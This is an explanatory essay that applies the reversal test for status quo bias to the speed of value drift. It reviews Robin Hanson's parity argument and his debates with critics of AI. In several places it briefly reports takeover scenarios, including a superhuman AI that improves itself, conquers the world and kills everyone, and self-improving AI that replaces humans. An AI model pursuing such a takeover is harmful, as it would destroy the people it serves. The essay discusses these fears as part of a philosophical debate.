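# The reversal test for status quo bias applied to value drift

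## The reversal test and the question it puts to value drift

The reversal test checks a judgment for bias in favour of how things already are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published it in 2006, in an article on human enhancement, but it applies to almost anything that can rise or fall by degrees. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower something seems to believe that its present level is better than any level nearby, and Bostrom and Ord ask them to explain why.

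A society's values can change faster or slower, and many people have conflicting attitudes to the speed of change. They dislike the thought of grandchildren, or more distant descendants, whose values they would find alien, but they also dislike the thought of today's values staying fixed for ever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes feeling this conflict in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Carlsmith supposes for the sake of argument that human values, left alone, would drift until the world our descendants made was worthless by our lights. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to control it more, yet Carlsmith's discomfort at controlling the values of future people "persists (at least for me)".

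In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill similarly fears both that some power will fix its values permanently and what unchecked competition between cultures would do to values. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on the blog Overcoming Bias, suspects that many people who want to restrain this competition really want to preserve current values, because they think those values are the best and expect them to lose an open contest. Hanson grants that MacAskill is less sure than most that current values are best.

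### Value drift, its speed, and a freeze

Value drift is change over time in what people, or those who come after them, care about. Contributors to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, apply the term to individuals and communities, and say that drift can be welcome (we may grow wiser) or unwelcome (we may lose commitments we prize). LessWrong's entry *Value drift* extends the term to AI systems and emphasizes unintended changes. Researchers in cultural evolution use "drift" more narrowly. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* describes cultural drift as random fluctuation in how common a trait is, caused by sampling errors as people pass traits on. Value drift in the broad sense also includes changes that come from argument, imitation or competition between groups, and calling a change value drift doesn't imply that it is for better or worse.

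The speed of value change is distinct from its direction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) represents a person's values as a list of numbers V, or a point in a space with several axes. When the point moves from V(t) to V(t+1), the length of the step, ‖V(t+1) − V(t)‖, is the speed of change, and the step's direction is the direction of change. Two societies might start from the same attitude to religious dissent and move equally far from it in fifty years, one towards tolerance and the other towards persecution. Someone who welcomes the first change and dreads the second objects to its direction, since both changes happen at the same speed.

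A freeze holds present values fixed, so that the speed of change is zero or close to it. The more common term is lock-in, which usually also implies permanence. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* describes it as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer change. Steering is different. Carlsmith points out that a person can try to keep future values from becoming monstrous without locking in their own present opinions, since they may want to leave room for moral progress that they would endorse on reflection. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, but on one traditional view he would have come to reject it after hearing the full case against it. If so, an Aristotle who had stopped later generations from abolishing slavery would have made a mistake by his own standards.

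AI could slow down changes in people's values, although people who worry about AI and values often expect it to speed them up. In the model that Tomašev and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, each person has an AI assistant that estimates their values, V, from a running average of the past. At every step the assistant shifts V by α(M − V), where M is its estimate and α is the strength of its influence. If the user's values are moving steadily, M lags behind V, so the assistant pulls the user back towards what they used to care about. The researchers warn that a constant pull like this can keep whole groups from adapting when their circumstances change. They also cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which alter what a person cares about, as a reason against anchoring people to their current values.

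### Status quo bias

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational)" preference for an option because it is the existing one. This definition excludes a good deal of ordinary conservatism. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then let them trade, and about nine in ten kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord don't count this as a clear case of bias. The students may have grown fond of their gifts within minutes, and it isn't a mistake to keep something out of fondness for it.

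Bostrom and Ord treat status quo bias as an error of judgment, in which someone wrongly rates one option above another because it is the status quo. They argue that fondness doesn't excuse this error in ethics, where the task is to judge which outcome is better, not to report what one likes. People's feelings about a change still count as part of its consequences. The same distinction applies to attitudes toward value drift. A grandmother who loves the customs she grew up with, and would be sad to see them go, makes no error. She would make one if her only reason for concluding that a society with those customs was better for its members was that the customs were already there.

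Bostrom and Ord concede that irrationality is hard to prove. Psychologists have found in many settings that people support an option more once they hear that it is the existing one. Bostrom and Ord take this as a reason to suspect bias, but some method is still needed to check particular cases. Accusations alone would not settle them, because supporters of a change can accuse its opponents of a bias against the new and be accused in turn of a bias in its favour.

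### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord considered a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Critics had predicted that cleverer people would be more easily bored, more competitive, or better at inventing weapons, and that the world would be worse on balance. Bostrom and Ord respond by asking whether it would then be good to lower intelligence by some safe method, and nearly all the critics would say no.

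In its general form, the reversal test applies to any proposal to change a parameter, meaning a quantity that can take higher or lower values. People who judge that the change would have bad consequences overall should also evaluate a change to the same parameter in the opposite direction. If they judge that this would be bad overall too, they must explain why no change in the parameter could make things better. If they have no such explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

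Bostrom and Ord illustrate the rationale with a graph that plots the goodness of the social consequences, G(λ), against the parameter λ. Arrows mark the curve's few peaks. Each peak is a local optimum, a value of λ from which any small change makes things worse. Most points on the curve lie on a slope, where a small change in one direction improves matters. So a person who rejects both a small increase and a small decrease is claiming that the current value is a local optimum. When the parameter has a wide range of possible values and only a few are local optima, it would be a surprising coincidence if the actual value happened to be one, so the burden of proof shifts to the person who rejects both changes.

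The argument treats the present level's position on the curve as unrelated to the curve's height. If something has been pushing the level towards a peak, finding it there would be no coincidence. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the ratio of heart size to body size, which natural selection would have corrected had a different ratio served our ancestors better. They consider four ways of meeting the burden: evolutionary adaptation, transition costs, risk, and an ethics that counts only benefits to people who will exist in any case.

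The size of the step also matters, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose someone opposes both doubling a quantity and halving it. If the curve is continuous, it has a peak somewhere between half the present level and twice that level, but not necessarily at the present level. A peak somewhere in so wide an interval is not very surprising, so the test gives a less definite verdict on large changes.

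Bostrom and Ord also infer that if a person changes their judgment after taking the test, status quo bias must have affected the earlier judgment. This seems too quick, because a question can change someone's mind by raising a consideration they had overlooked, which is different from favouring the existing state because it exists. In their own statement of the test, they draw the safer conclusion that a failure to answer is grounds for suspicion.

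Bostrom and Ord say explicitly that people can pass the reversal test. For example, a person may sensibly oppose making everyone four inches taller and also oppose making everyone four inches shorter, because doors, vehicles and clothes fit people's present heights and extra height brings no obvious benefit.

Another way to pass the test is to accept the reversal. The political philosopher Michael Sandel opposed genetic enhancement because he thought parents should remain "open to the unbidden" in their children. He would apparently agree that parents should have less influence over their children than they have now, and Bostrom and Ord allow that this view may pass. The example is close to value drift because the parameter is the control one generation has over the next. Bostrom and Ord also ask anyone who objects that germ-line engineering would increase that control whether it would be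 good to reduce it.

The reversal test applies only to judgments about overall consequences. If someone thinks it is wrong to shape the minds of descendants whatever the results, the test cannot fully assess that view, though it can still check any claims about consequences that come with it.

### The example of lifespan

Sandel had used the same reasoning three years before the article appeared. He sat on the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president and was chaired by Leon Kass. In March 2003 the council discussed a staff paper on slowing human aging, which described eight worrying effects that much longer lives might have, five on individuals and three on society. According to the transcript of that session, part of the council's *Beyond Therapy* (2003) project, Sandel granted all eight for the sake of argument and asked what followed.

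Average life expectancy was then about 78 years, up from about 48 a century earlier. Sandel reasoned that if the nearness of death spurs people to achieve things, it should have spurred them more when life expectancy was 48. If vigorous old people block the young from jobs and slow innovation, a faster turnover of generations would be better still. Some of the paper's authors might welcome shorter lives on these grounds. Those who would not were assuming that 78 years was just right on all eight counts, and Sandel wondered whether this gave "undue moral weight to the given".

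Kass did not think the past century was an adequate precedent, because its gains had come from fewer infant deaths and success against particular diseases, while the underlying process of aging had not changed. Kass also suggested that the worries still needed an answer after the reversal question was raised, and Sandel agreed that the question was not decisive, since a person could follow it in either direction. Another member, Rebecca Dresser, heard in the paper a tone of "let's preserve the status quo" and wanted to tie its concerns to something objective, such as the limits of natural resources, because otherwise there was no way to say why lives should not be shorter, or longer. Dresser's request is a fair description of what an argument needs to pass the reversal test, which is a reason that bears on the level itself and would still hold if the present level were different.

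The Council's final report came close to applying the reversal test to its own view. After expressing many reservations about longer lives, the members asked whether humanity had "already gone too far in increasing longevity". They wrote that they would not favour reversing the increase, but did not regard the present average as ideal. They then remarked that average lifespan had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum had hardly moved. Bostrom and Ord, who quote the passage, complain that the Council dropped the subject there. The Council's remark is a reasonable one, because a return to more early deaths is not the opposite of extending the maximum. But as Bostrom and Ord reply, the reversal question can also be asked about the maximum, and the Council gave no reason for thinking the present maximum better than a slightly lower or higher one.

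In the Council's defense, its reservations concerned "substantially longer" lives, and the test is weaker for large steps. The Council was also consistent when it denied that the present lifespan is ideal, since a local optimum need not be the highest point on the curve. But neither point provides the missing explanation.

### The double reversal test

People who reject both directions often cite the drawbacks and dangers of making any change. Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to address such replies. They introduce it with a story about a poisoned water supply.

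1. A chemical gets into the water. Nobody can remove it, there is no other source, and it will cause mild brain damage in the whole population.
2. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the damage. It seems clear that people should take it. They do, and average intelligence stays where it was.
3. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so if people do nothing they will gradually become more intelligent than they ever were.
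4. Someone proposes to keep intelligence at its usual level by pouring poison into the water. The proposal seems absurd.

If it is right to reject the poison in the fourth step, then it is good for the population to end up more intelligent than before. A population that took the therapy without ever being exposed to the chemical would have ended up just as intelligent. So there is a strong reason, though Bostrom and Ord call it only prima facie, to think that the therapy would have been good without any poisoning.

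The general version replaces intelligence with any parameter that people want neither raised nor lowered. A person first considers whether it would be good to intervene to hold the parameter steady if a natural factor threatened to move it. If so, the person then considers whether it would be good to undo the intervention if the factor later vanished. Someone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second has in effect approved the new level that the parameter would reach with the intervention still in place.

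The story separates two meanings of "status quo": the current level of the parameter, which people protect when they take the therapy, and whatever happens if nobody acts, which they accept when they leave the water alone. In ordinary cases the two coincide, so it is hard to tell which of them a person is attached to. The double test also accounts for many of the usual defences, because someone who judges, all things considered, that the poison should not go back into the water has already weighed the risks of a cleverer population and the difficulty of adjusting to it.

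One objection is that the people in the story have had years to get used to the therapy, so the later rise in intelligence disturbs them less than a sudden enhancement would. Bostrom and Ord accept that this could happen but doubt that it would make enough difference to decide the matter. The double test does not always favour change. If growth hormone had kept average height steady while something else was making people shorter, and that other factor went away, it might be reasonable to stop the hormone. The answer to the second question would then be yes, and the test would not undermine the preference for present heights.

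Both tests differ from a simpler exercise that sometimes goes by a similar name. In an example from the EA Forum's entry on the reversal test, a person deciding whether to move to a new city imagines already living there and asks whether they would move back. This exercise switches which of two options is the status quo, whereas the reversal test keeps the status quo fixed and adds a third option, a change in the opposite direction.

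### Faster, slower, or neither

For value drift, the parameter to test is the speed at which values change. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson argues that people who fear AI with changed values should, to be consistent, fear all descendants with changed values. He reports a common reply that AI is different because it might change faster. Hanson doubts that this speed should be measured in years rather than in the number of events that the creatures concerned live through. With either measure, people who give this reply object to an increase in speed, so one can ask whether they would like a decrease.

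Some people who object to faster value drift would welcome slower drift, and the reversal test gives no reason to suspect them of status quo bias. Others would refuse to slow the change even a little, and would find a complete freeze worse still. The question is whether they reject both faster drift and a freeze because of status quo bias or because of a reasoned preference about the speed and direction of value change. They may think the pace they grew up with is right because it is familiar. Or they may have a reason to prefer a speed near the present one, or may object to where values are heading and have misleadingly expressed this as an objection to speed.

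## The debate record: is fear of AI a fear of fast value change?

Hanson has argued for more than a decade that people who fear AI with strange values mostly have a much older fear of descendants with strange values. This is a parity argument, since he treats value change through AI as the same kind of thing as value change between human generations and concludes that people should judge the two alike. If he is right, much of the opposition to AI is really opposition to fast value change. He has pressed several people who worry about AI on this point, and their answers differ.

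### The parity argument

Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in reply to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in the 2013 anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*. An admirer later copied the reply online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy what people value unless programmed to preserve it. Hanson thought this concern had little to do with machines and followed from three long trends. Humanity's total capacity has grown. That growth has sped up, mostly in a few big jumps, from primates to humans to farmers to industry. Values have also changed, and they changed faster when capacity did. Since people live at least as long as they used to, they now see values change more in a lifetime. Older people therefore share the world with younger people who have more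 power and whose values they dislike, and the gap widens as change accelerates.

Hanson then quoted the chapter's passage about beings so superior to us that we could offer them nothing in a negotiation, replacing "machines" and "AI" with "descendants" in brackets. The warning still makes sense with that change, and Hanson inferred that it hardly matters whether our descendants are machines or "biological meat", or whether their power comes from intelligence or brute strength.

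The substitution shows that the passage gives no reason specific to machines, but not that the warning is as likely to come true of grandchildren as of machines. The person who copied out the reply similarly objects, on Muehlhauser and Salamon's behalf, that one can call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our "child", but nobody would conclude that we should treat it as we treat our children. Someone who wants to apply the ethics of parenthood to AI has to argue that AI resembles descendants in the ways that matter.

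Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted AI with a transparent design and a clearly defined goal, and wanted the world to slow its progress until somebody knew how to build it. Hanson called people like them "value totalitarians". He defined a value totalitarian as a central power that controls everything related to values in order to prevent unwanted value change, and will give up growth in capacity to do it. He was drawing an analogy with political totalitarians, who control social institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change and will give up economic growth to do it. Hanson doubted that the plan could work. Transparent AI would have to come early and be efficient, and either every team building AI would have to agree on good values or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. He was also wary of the concentration of power this would require, but he conceded that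 value totalitarianism "deserves to be among the range of responses considered".

In 2018 Hanson returned to the argument and wrote that the drift of human values looked like a random walk with no obvious limit. The typical distance from the start of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it grows ever more slowly but never stops growing. Most human value drift happens as new people replace old ones, and Hanson didn't see why new people with new values were less of a problem than new AIs with new values. He granted that AIs could in principle have any values, but he expected early AIs to work alongside humans in jobs that humans used to do, which would keep the AIs' values within a familiar range for a while.

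He also conceded that AI may bring faster change, and that faster change makes value drift worse for people with "intermediate discount rates". Their concern for the future declines gradually, so they care about the next few generations but much less about what follows. Speed matters less to people who care only about the next few years, because they will see little drift at any likely speed. It also matters less to people who care equally about all future ages, because values will eventually drift far from today's whether that takes a thousand years or a million.

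The alarm that followed ChatGPT prompted a third version, in April 2023. It has three assumptions:

1. Human cultures are very plastic, as anthropologists have documented.
2. Over the last hundred thousand years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. Technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

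Hanson concluded that even without AI, our descendants will probably soon have very different values, and that if this happens soon enough, they will live alongside us and be more powerful than we are. He compared this default future with the scenario that most worried his followers, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. In that scenario, he argued, the descendants come from "metal and math", the change is even faster, and a lone AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. Hanson admitted that people in the default future could hope to retire on their investments, but he thought this far from assured if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years at current rates.

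Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so a fiftyfold acceleration would make it double in less than four months. It is hard to see what could cause that except AI or something very like it, such as computer copies of human brains, the subject of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. So the world without AI that he uses for comparison already contains most of the upheaval that people associate with AI. Without the third assumption, the parity argument still supports the claim that human values could drift as far as AI values, but not that they would do so within the lifetimes of people now alive.

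In the same month, Hanson argued in the Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) that people treat AIs as alien probably in part because of prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind", and in part because they fear change, a fear made worse by our ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

The most recent version is Hanson's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They reason that knowing how a mind was shaped does little to help us predict what it will want in new circumstances. Natural selection shaped humans to seek nourishment and offspring, but humans ended up liking sucralose and sex with contraception. They conclude that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us.

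In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* Hanson replies that this argument proves too much. If we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", selection or training will change them in ways we can't predict, and they will be stronger than we are, so the same reasoning implies that they will kill us, whatever they are made of. Hanson takes this as a reason to doubt the premises. He thinks that knowing how a mind was trained lets us predict some of what it will want, and that people may be able to keep influencing AIs long after the early stages by rewarding some behaviours and not others. When people tell him that humans are less pliable than AIs, he answers that culture makes humans quite pliable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat culture as minor compared with DNA.

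Readers of the review discussed prediction in January 2026. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for sucralose was predictable because a creature that evolved a rough sugar detector will respond to anything that triggers it. Erich Grunewald doubted that this reasoning would work for poetry, chess or monasticism, which nobody could have derived from natural selection. As Grunewald intended, this supports the view that trained minds are unpredictable. But the examples are all human, so they also support Hanson's claim that unpredictability is not specific to AI.

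### Voting against every change

The 2023 version also contains something close to a reversal test. Hanson, who has spent four decades among futurists and their audiences, reports that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He infers that if people in the past had understood what was coming, most would probably have voted against most of the changes that made the present. If change has been good on balance, that is partly because our ancestors did not foresee it. Hanson says that fifty years ago the public thought it could vividly see a future of nuclear energy "and basically voted no". He fears that the world will now vote to stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress halts.

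Bias would explain such a series of votes well. Foragers would vote to keep their values, medieval farmers would vote to keep theirs, and we would vote to keep ours. If there is one right answer, these voters can't all be right that values should have stopped changing with them. But Hanson describes voters only as refusing to go forward, and doesn't say whether they would like to go back. He comes closer to that question in a later conversation, when he mentions *Against Civilization*, a collection of essays whose contributors think people were happier as foragers. Hanson rejects their view but calls it coherent. The reversal test doesn't count against them either, since they accept the reversal. It applies to the much larger number of people who dread the next transformation but wouldn't undo the last one.

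Hanson offers little evidence about how past people would have voted. His two recorded cases, nuclear power and the genetic engineering of humans, are weak support. People opposed nuclear power largely because they feared accidents, weapons and waste, and someone can fear those without minding if their grandchildren have new values. A reader of the 2023 version objected on similar grounds. The reader, like Yudkowsky and others who fear AI, welcomes new technology in general but singles out superhuman AI because it could do to humans what humans have done to less intelligent species. If people oppose one change and welcome most others, a general fear of change is a poor explanation.

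Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks it very likely to destroy everything of value, disputed the history in a recorded conversation with Hanson. He argued that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian brought to the present would get over the shock, see a great deal of good in it, and on reflection adopt most modern attitudes, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson answered that they would hate our neglect of their gods and family lines, disrespect for elders, self-indulgence, promiscuity, and putting romance before duty to family. Mowshowitz thought some of these old values were means to an end. He said people worshipped Apollo to get something from him, and would stop once they learned that it didn't work. Hanson then allowed that people might come to approve of most strange futures if they had time to adapt, even though they disapprove when someone describes those futures in the abstract.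 This is a large concession, because if time to adapt would change their minds, their first reaction is weak evidence both that the change is bad and that they would go on rejecting it.

### What people say when pressed on speed

The conversation with Mowshowitz was one of several that Hanson posted in the spring of 2023. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz condensed Hanson's conversations with Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Katja Grace and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Lantz linked to the videos and warned readers that the lines are paraphrases, so his account is good evidence of what each person argued but not of their exact wording. In *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, Aaronson confirms his hour-long conversation with Hanson, which is on YouTube, and says that it was Hanson's idea.

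Hanson asked Grace whether fears about AI concern the speed of value change or a difference in the kind of change. Grace doubted at first that human values had changed so much. She suggested that the means people use to get what they want have changed, while core values such as the experience of happiness have stayed. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Grace later asked about delaying change to gain more control over future values. Hanson thought a delay was unlikely to make any difference in the long run. He also thought it unfair to descendants, who should be able to choose what they become, and he doubted that people would learn much while they waited. He suggested that if engineers in 1960 had stopped to think about computers for twenty years before building any, they would not have come up with much.

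Hanson's post *AI Risk Again* adds that a slowdown may prevent some progress as well as delay it. People who call for a slowdown seem to assume that the same progress will still happen over a longer period, but he fears that progress is too fragile for that. He points out that for seventy years, regulations inspired by nightmare scenarios have kept nuclear power from achieving most of its potential.

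The downside of delay is a serious consideration, but the claim that delay makes no difference in the long run assumes that values follow a random walk. If they do, a pause only postpones the point at which they become strange. Grace was asking for time to learn how to steer value change, and if people did learn, they could change where values end up. One reader of these debates argued that ten years of thought is a very small part of a future that could last a billion years, and that there is little reason to give up on understanding value change after trying for so short a time.

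Mowshowitz did complain about the speed of change. He thought people's ability to adapt to the current rate was already borderline, and he saw many signs that society was handling it badly. Hanson disagreed. He said people would still adapt if the economy doubled every year, and that change was more disruptive a century ago, when people were moving from farms to cities, because more of it happened where they could see it. He also said change won't outrun our ability to adapt, because the limits of that ability would restrain its speed.

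Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson answered that he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. This makes his assurance much weaker. If AIs became the dominant actors, the economy could adapt well to a pace of change that bewildered most humans. A doubling every year is also only fifteen times the present pace, while Hanson forecast more than fifty times.

Aaronson's answer focused on speed. He thought people would accept a 1% change in each generation, even though the changes would add up to a very different future. He thought an abrupt takeover, like an alien invasion or the arrival of modern humans among the Neanderthals, would be far more worrying, partly because we would have much less chance to influence whatever replaced us. Hanson replied that Aaronson might then just want to slow down change in general, rather than be worried about AI in particular. Aaronson said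 he found it hard to imagine a world in which technology advanced but never in the direction of AI.

Aaronson chose 1% as an illustration. If each generation replaces 1% of the values it inherits, 37% of the original values remain after a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years. At fifty times that speed, which Hanson expects for human culture even without AI, a single generation would replace about 40%, far more than the gradual change Aaronson had in mind. Hanson is right that anyone who holds strictly to Aaronson's limit should object to Hanson's default future as well as to AI.

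Aaronson may care more about abruptness than about speed, however. He said he had little in common with his two-year-old self, but could identify with that child through a chain of intermediate selves, each close to the next. Hanson answered that AI will also change continuously, with each version much like the one before. Aaronson replied that people worry about self-improving AI because it seems to break the chain. On this view, many small steps in quick succession might be tolerable, while one large step would not be, even if both produced the same total change in the same time. In the comments on his post, Aaronson also gave precedents for the large step: humans have displaced less intelligent species, and technologically advanced civilizations have wiped out less advanced ones. He concluded that we face "radical uncertainty" and urgently need more research.

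### Two replies to parity

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, rejects the premise that human and AI values could drift equally far. He thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases toward certain values, and that AI systems need not have them. So someone who worries that future agents will have very different and bad values has good reason to focus on AI. Someone replying to Hanson's 2012 comment made the same point more bluntly, saying that human generations have disagreed about which god to believe in and whether one may kill one's enemies, while an AI might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware.

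In the conversation with Grace, Hanson answers that companies will make AIs act as if they shared our values because such AIs sell better, and that children also acquire values through pressure to act a certain way. In the conversation with Aaronson, he adds that a pessimist has to believe that some human core keeps our descendants within reasonable bounds, whatever their technology and culture, while nothing similar restrains AI. He complains that people who assume this asymmetry can't explain much about why it holds. Garfinkel's point about biology is at least the beginning of an explanation, though it gets weaker the more our descendants alter their biology.

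Garfinkel agrees with Hanson on other matters, and thinks technology has changed societies far more than random drift in values has. In his view, the shift to farming came first, and to a significant degree it made people more accepting of slavery and less attached to equality. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. This supports Hanson's second assumption, that values follow economic change. It also suggests that anyone who wants to slow value change would have to slow technology, because guarding values alone would do little.

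Carlsmith's 2024 reply concedes far more to Hanson. Carlsmith does think Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson takes it for granted that law will still protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. But he is willing to suppose that Hanson is right about drift in human values, and he takes this as a reason for more control over those values, not for calm about AI.

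Hanson likes to remind people how glad they are that the ancient Greeks didn't stop values from changing. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't aim at someone with different values. If we set in motion a future full of beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would, on reflection, be glad about how values changed, as Aristotle might be about the end of slavery. Hanson can't easily say that they would, because he holds that values changed mostly through competition and new circumstances, and little through argument. Carlsmith observes that Hanson seems to want us to follow the example of people who, on Hanson's own account, would be horrified by the result.

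Hanson also compares controlling future values to brainwashing. Carlsmith answers with a story about a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder towards another button, which creates a moral philosopher called Bill, hasn't brainwashed Sally, since she never existed. The person who copied out Hanson's 2012 reply similarly notes that anyone who builds an AI gives it some values, so not trying to make it friendly is also a choice. Carlsmith grants that present methods of training AI are closer to altering an existing mind, and that the worry about brainwashing is more serious there.

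If the parity argument is right, people should judge the two kinds of value change alike, but they could be calm or alarmed about both. Hanson needs further premises to recommend calm. He argues that global control is dangerous, that progress is fragile, and that a civilization that prevented its descendants from changing would stay in the solar system and slowly decay. A person could accept parity but weigh the harms of control differently, and Mowshowitz more or less did. When Hanson said that control over future values would require some form of world government, with enormous perils, Mowshowitz broadly agreed and said he would accept it to avoid disaster.

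### Speed, destination, or both

Grace told Hanson that she would not like a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger, with nobody there to enjoy anything. Reaching that world slowly would not make it better, and she wanted delay only as a way to avoid it. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted a slowdown for the same kind of reason. Garfinkel and Carlsmith also worry about where values end up. Aaronson told Hanson that Yudkowsky's followers say explicitly that they don't mind being replaced by something merely different, but fear being replaced by something trivial that we would not value at all.

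Mowshowitz objects to both the pace of change and the values he expects AI to bring. He would be mostly content with a civilization that spread across the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, although those values are far from his own. So he accepts very different values if they stay within the range that biological humans have produced, but he expects AI to leave that range. He also complains that people can barely adapt to the present pace, and this objection would still apply if AI had acceptable values.

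Even Hanson has preferences about where change leads. In a recent interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says that he doesn't "put that much stock" in the future sharing his cultural values. He wants humanity to grow and its members to find their lives about as meaningful as most people always have. He had told Mowshowitz that a future of vast uniformity would disappoint him. He has also become less relaxed about change among humans, since in *Fear Change* he warns against value change that happens faster than we can vet it.

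Lantz suggests that critics of Hanson should say they fear catastrophes more than drift. Some places in the space of possible values are traps that a civilization can enter but never leave, and people have reason to avoid them whatever values they hope to end up with. Lantz compares these traps to "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores", and notes that Hanson's nightmare, a world government that forbids change forever, is also a trap. People who hold this view oppose a freeze on values and an AI takeover for the same reason, without having to think the present speed of value change is best.

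All of these people know the same arguments, and most of them have debated one another for years, so their views don't show what the public thinks. Among them, fear of AI is mainly a fear of where values will end up, and Hanson's diagnosis fits only part of it. The diagnosis fits Aaronson best. He accepts slow change and dreads a sudden replacement, yet he doesn't favour a general slowdown, and he told Hanson that the campaign that stopped nuclear power had in retrospect endangered the human race. He prefers gradual change because, he said, it gives us more chance to influence our successors. But that would be as good a reason to go slower than we do now as it is not to go faster.

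## What the test can show when the thing changed is the speed of value change

The people who argued with Hanson mostly discussed extremes, such as values changing dozens of times faster than they do now, or never changing again. The reversal test works best on much smaller changes in speed. Nobody seems to have published an application of the test, by name, to value drift. Anyone who wants one has to assemble it from Bostrom and Ord's article, philosophical work on moral progress, and a long-running argument over whether longer lives would slow moral change.

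### Small steps

Anyone taking the test first has to decide what is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose a society's values would reach a certain point in eighty years at their present speed of change. They would reach the same point in a hundred years if they changed 20% more slowly, and in sixty-four if they changed 25% faster. Someone who dislikes where the values are heading may well prefer to get there later, but their main objection is to the direction of change.

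The unit of time matters too. If people lived twice as long and values changed half as fast per year, a person would see as much change in a lifetime as before. Someone who hates to watch a familiar world disappear should probably measure change per lifetime, while someone who worries that laws can't keep up with new weapons should measure it per year.

The next step is to consider an equal change in the opposite direction. The opposite of somewhat faster change is somewhat slower change, not a freeze. We can measure "equal" by difference or by ratio. If we use differences, a freeze is the opposite of a doubling, since each differs from the present speed by the whole of that speed. If we use ratios, the opposite of a doubling is a halving, and no acceleration is large enough to have a freeze as its opposite. The two measures nearly agree for changes of a few per cent, which is one more reason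 to ask about small changes. Bringing back old values differs from slowing down because it is movement in another direction, and it can happen quickly.

The person then has to judge the overall consequences of each change, which is hard. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Toby Ord has since considered the related question of whether it would be good to bring all kinds of progress forward by a short period. If progress will cause humanity's end, for example through nuclear war or running out of resources too early, then advancing everything would be bad. Ord takes no position on how humanity is likely to end. But his argument shows that faster change could look good for fifty years and still be bad overall, and the same applies to faster change in values.

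Some people will not know whether slightly faster or slightly slower change would be better. The test does not apply to them, because it is aimed only at people who judge that both would be bad.

A comment on Owen Cotton-Barratt's EA Forum post *Against immortality* is a good model for asking about small steps. The commenter imagines one button that gives everybody an extra year of youthful life and another that removes a year of old age from everybody's life. The question is how many times someone should press each. People who would press neither have to explain why everyone now lives exactly the right length of time. The commenter would be much more hesitant about a button that made lives a hundred times longer. With one-year steps, society could watch the effects of one press and adjust before the next.

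We could imagine similar buttons that make values change 1% faster or 1% slower. But it would be harder to learn from each press, because the effects might take decades to appear, and by then the people judging them would have somewhat different values.

### A worked example

Numbers make it easier to see how much the size of the step matters. The curve below is made up for illustration and does not come from any of these writers. Let r be the speed of value change, with r = 1 as the present speed and r = 0 as a freeze. Let W(r) be how good things are overall at that speed:

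W(r) = br − cr²

The term br stands for what a society gains from change, such as the correction of mistakes, and cr² stands for what it loses. The losses grow more and more steeply as change speeds up. The best speed is b/(2c).

If someone rejects a freeze, then W(1) is greater than W(0), so b is greater than c. If they also reject a doubling, W(1) is greater than W(2), so b is less than 3c. Together these judgments imply that the best speed is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the current speed, but not that the current speed is best.

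Suppose that b = 1.2 and c = 1. The present speed then scores 0.2, a freeze scores 0, and a doubling scores −1.6. The best speed is 0.6, which scores 0.36. A person with these preferences prefers the present speed to either extreme but would welcome some slowdown, so they pass the reversal test. They would rather keep the present speed, though, than let it fall below 0.2.

People's actual preferences can have a similar shape. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey, carried out with Brian Earp and colleagues, in which 198 members of the British public chose between imaginary future worlds. In one choice, 69% preferred a population of 2 million who lived for 100 years to a population of 64 million who lived for 75. This preference for longer lives began to flip at about 150 years. The survey was small, and because it asked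 people to trade length of life against population size, it doesn't show what lifespan they think best in itself. But the group's preference for longer lives had a limit far above present lifespans.

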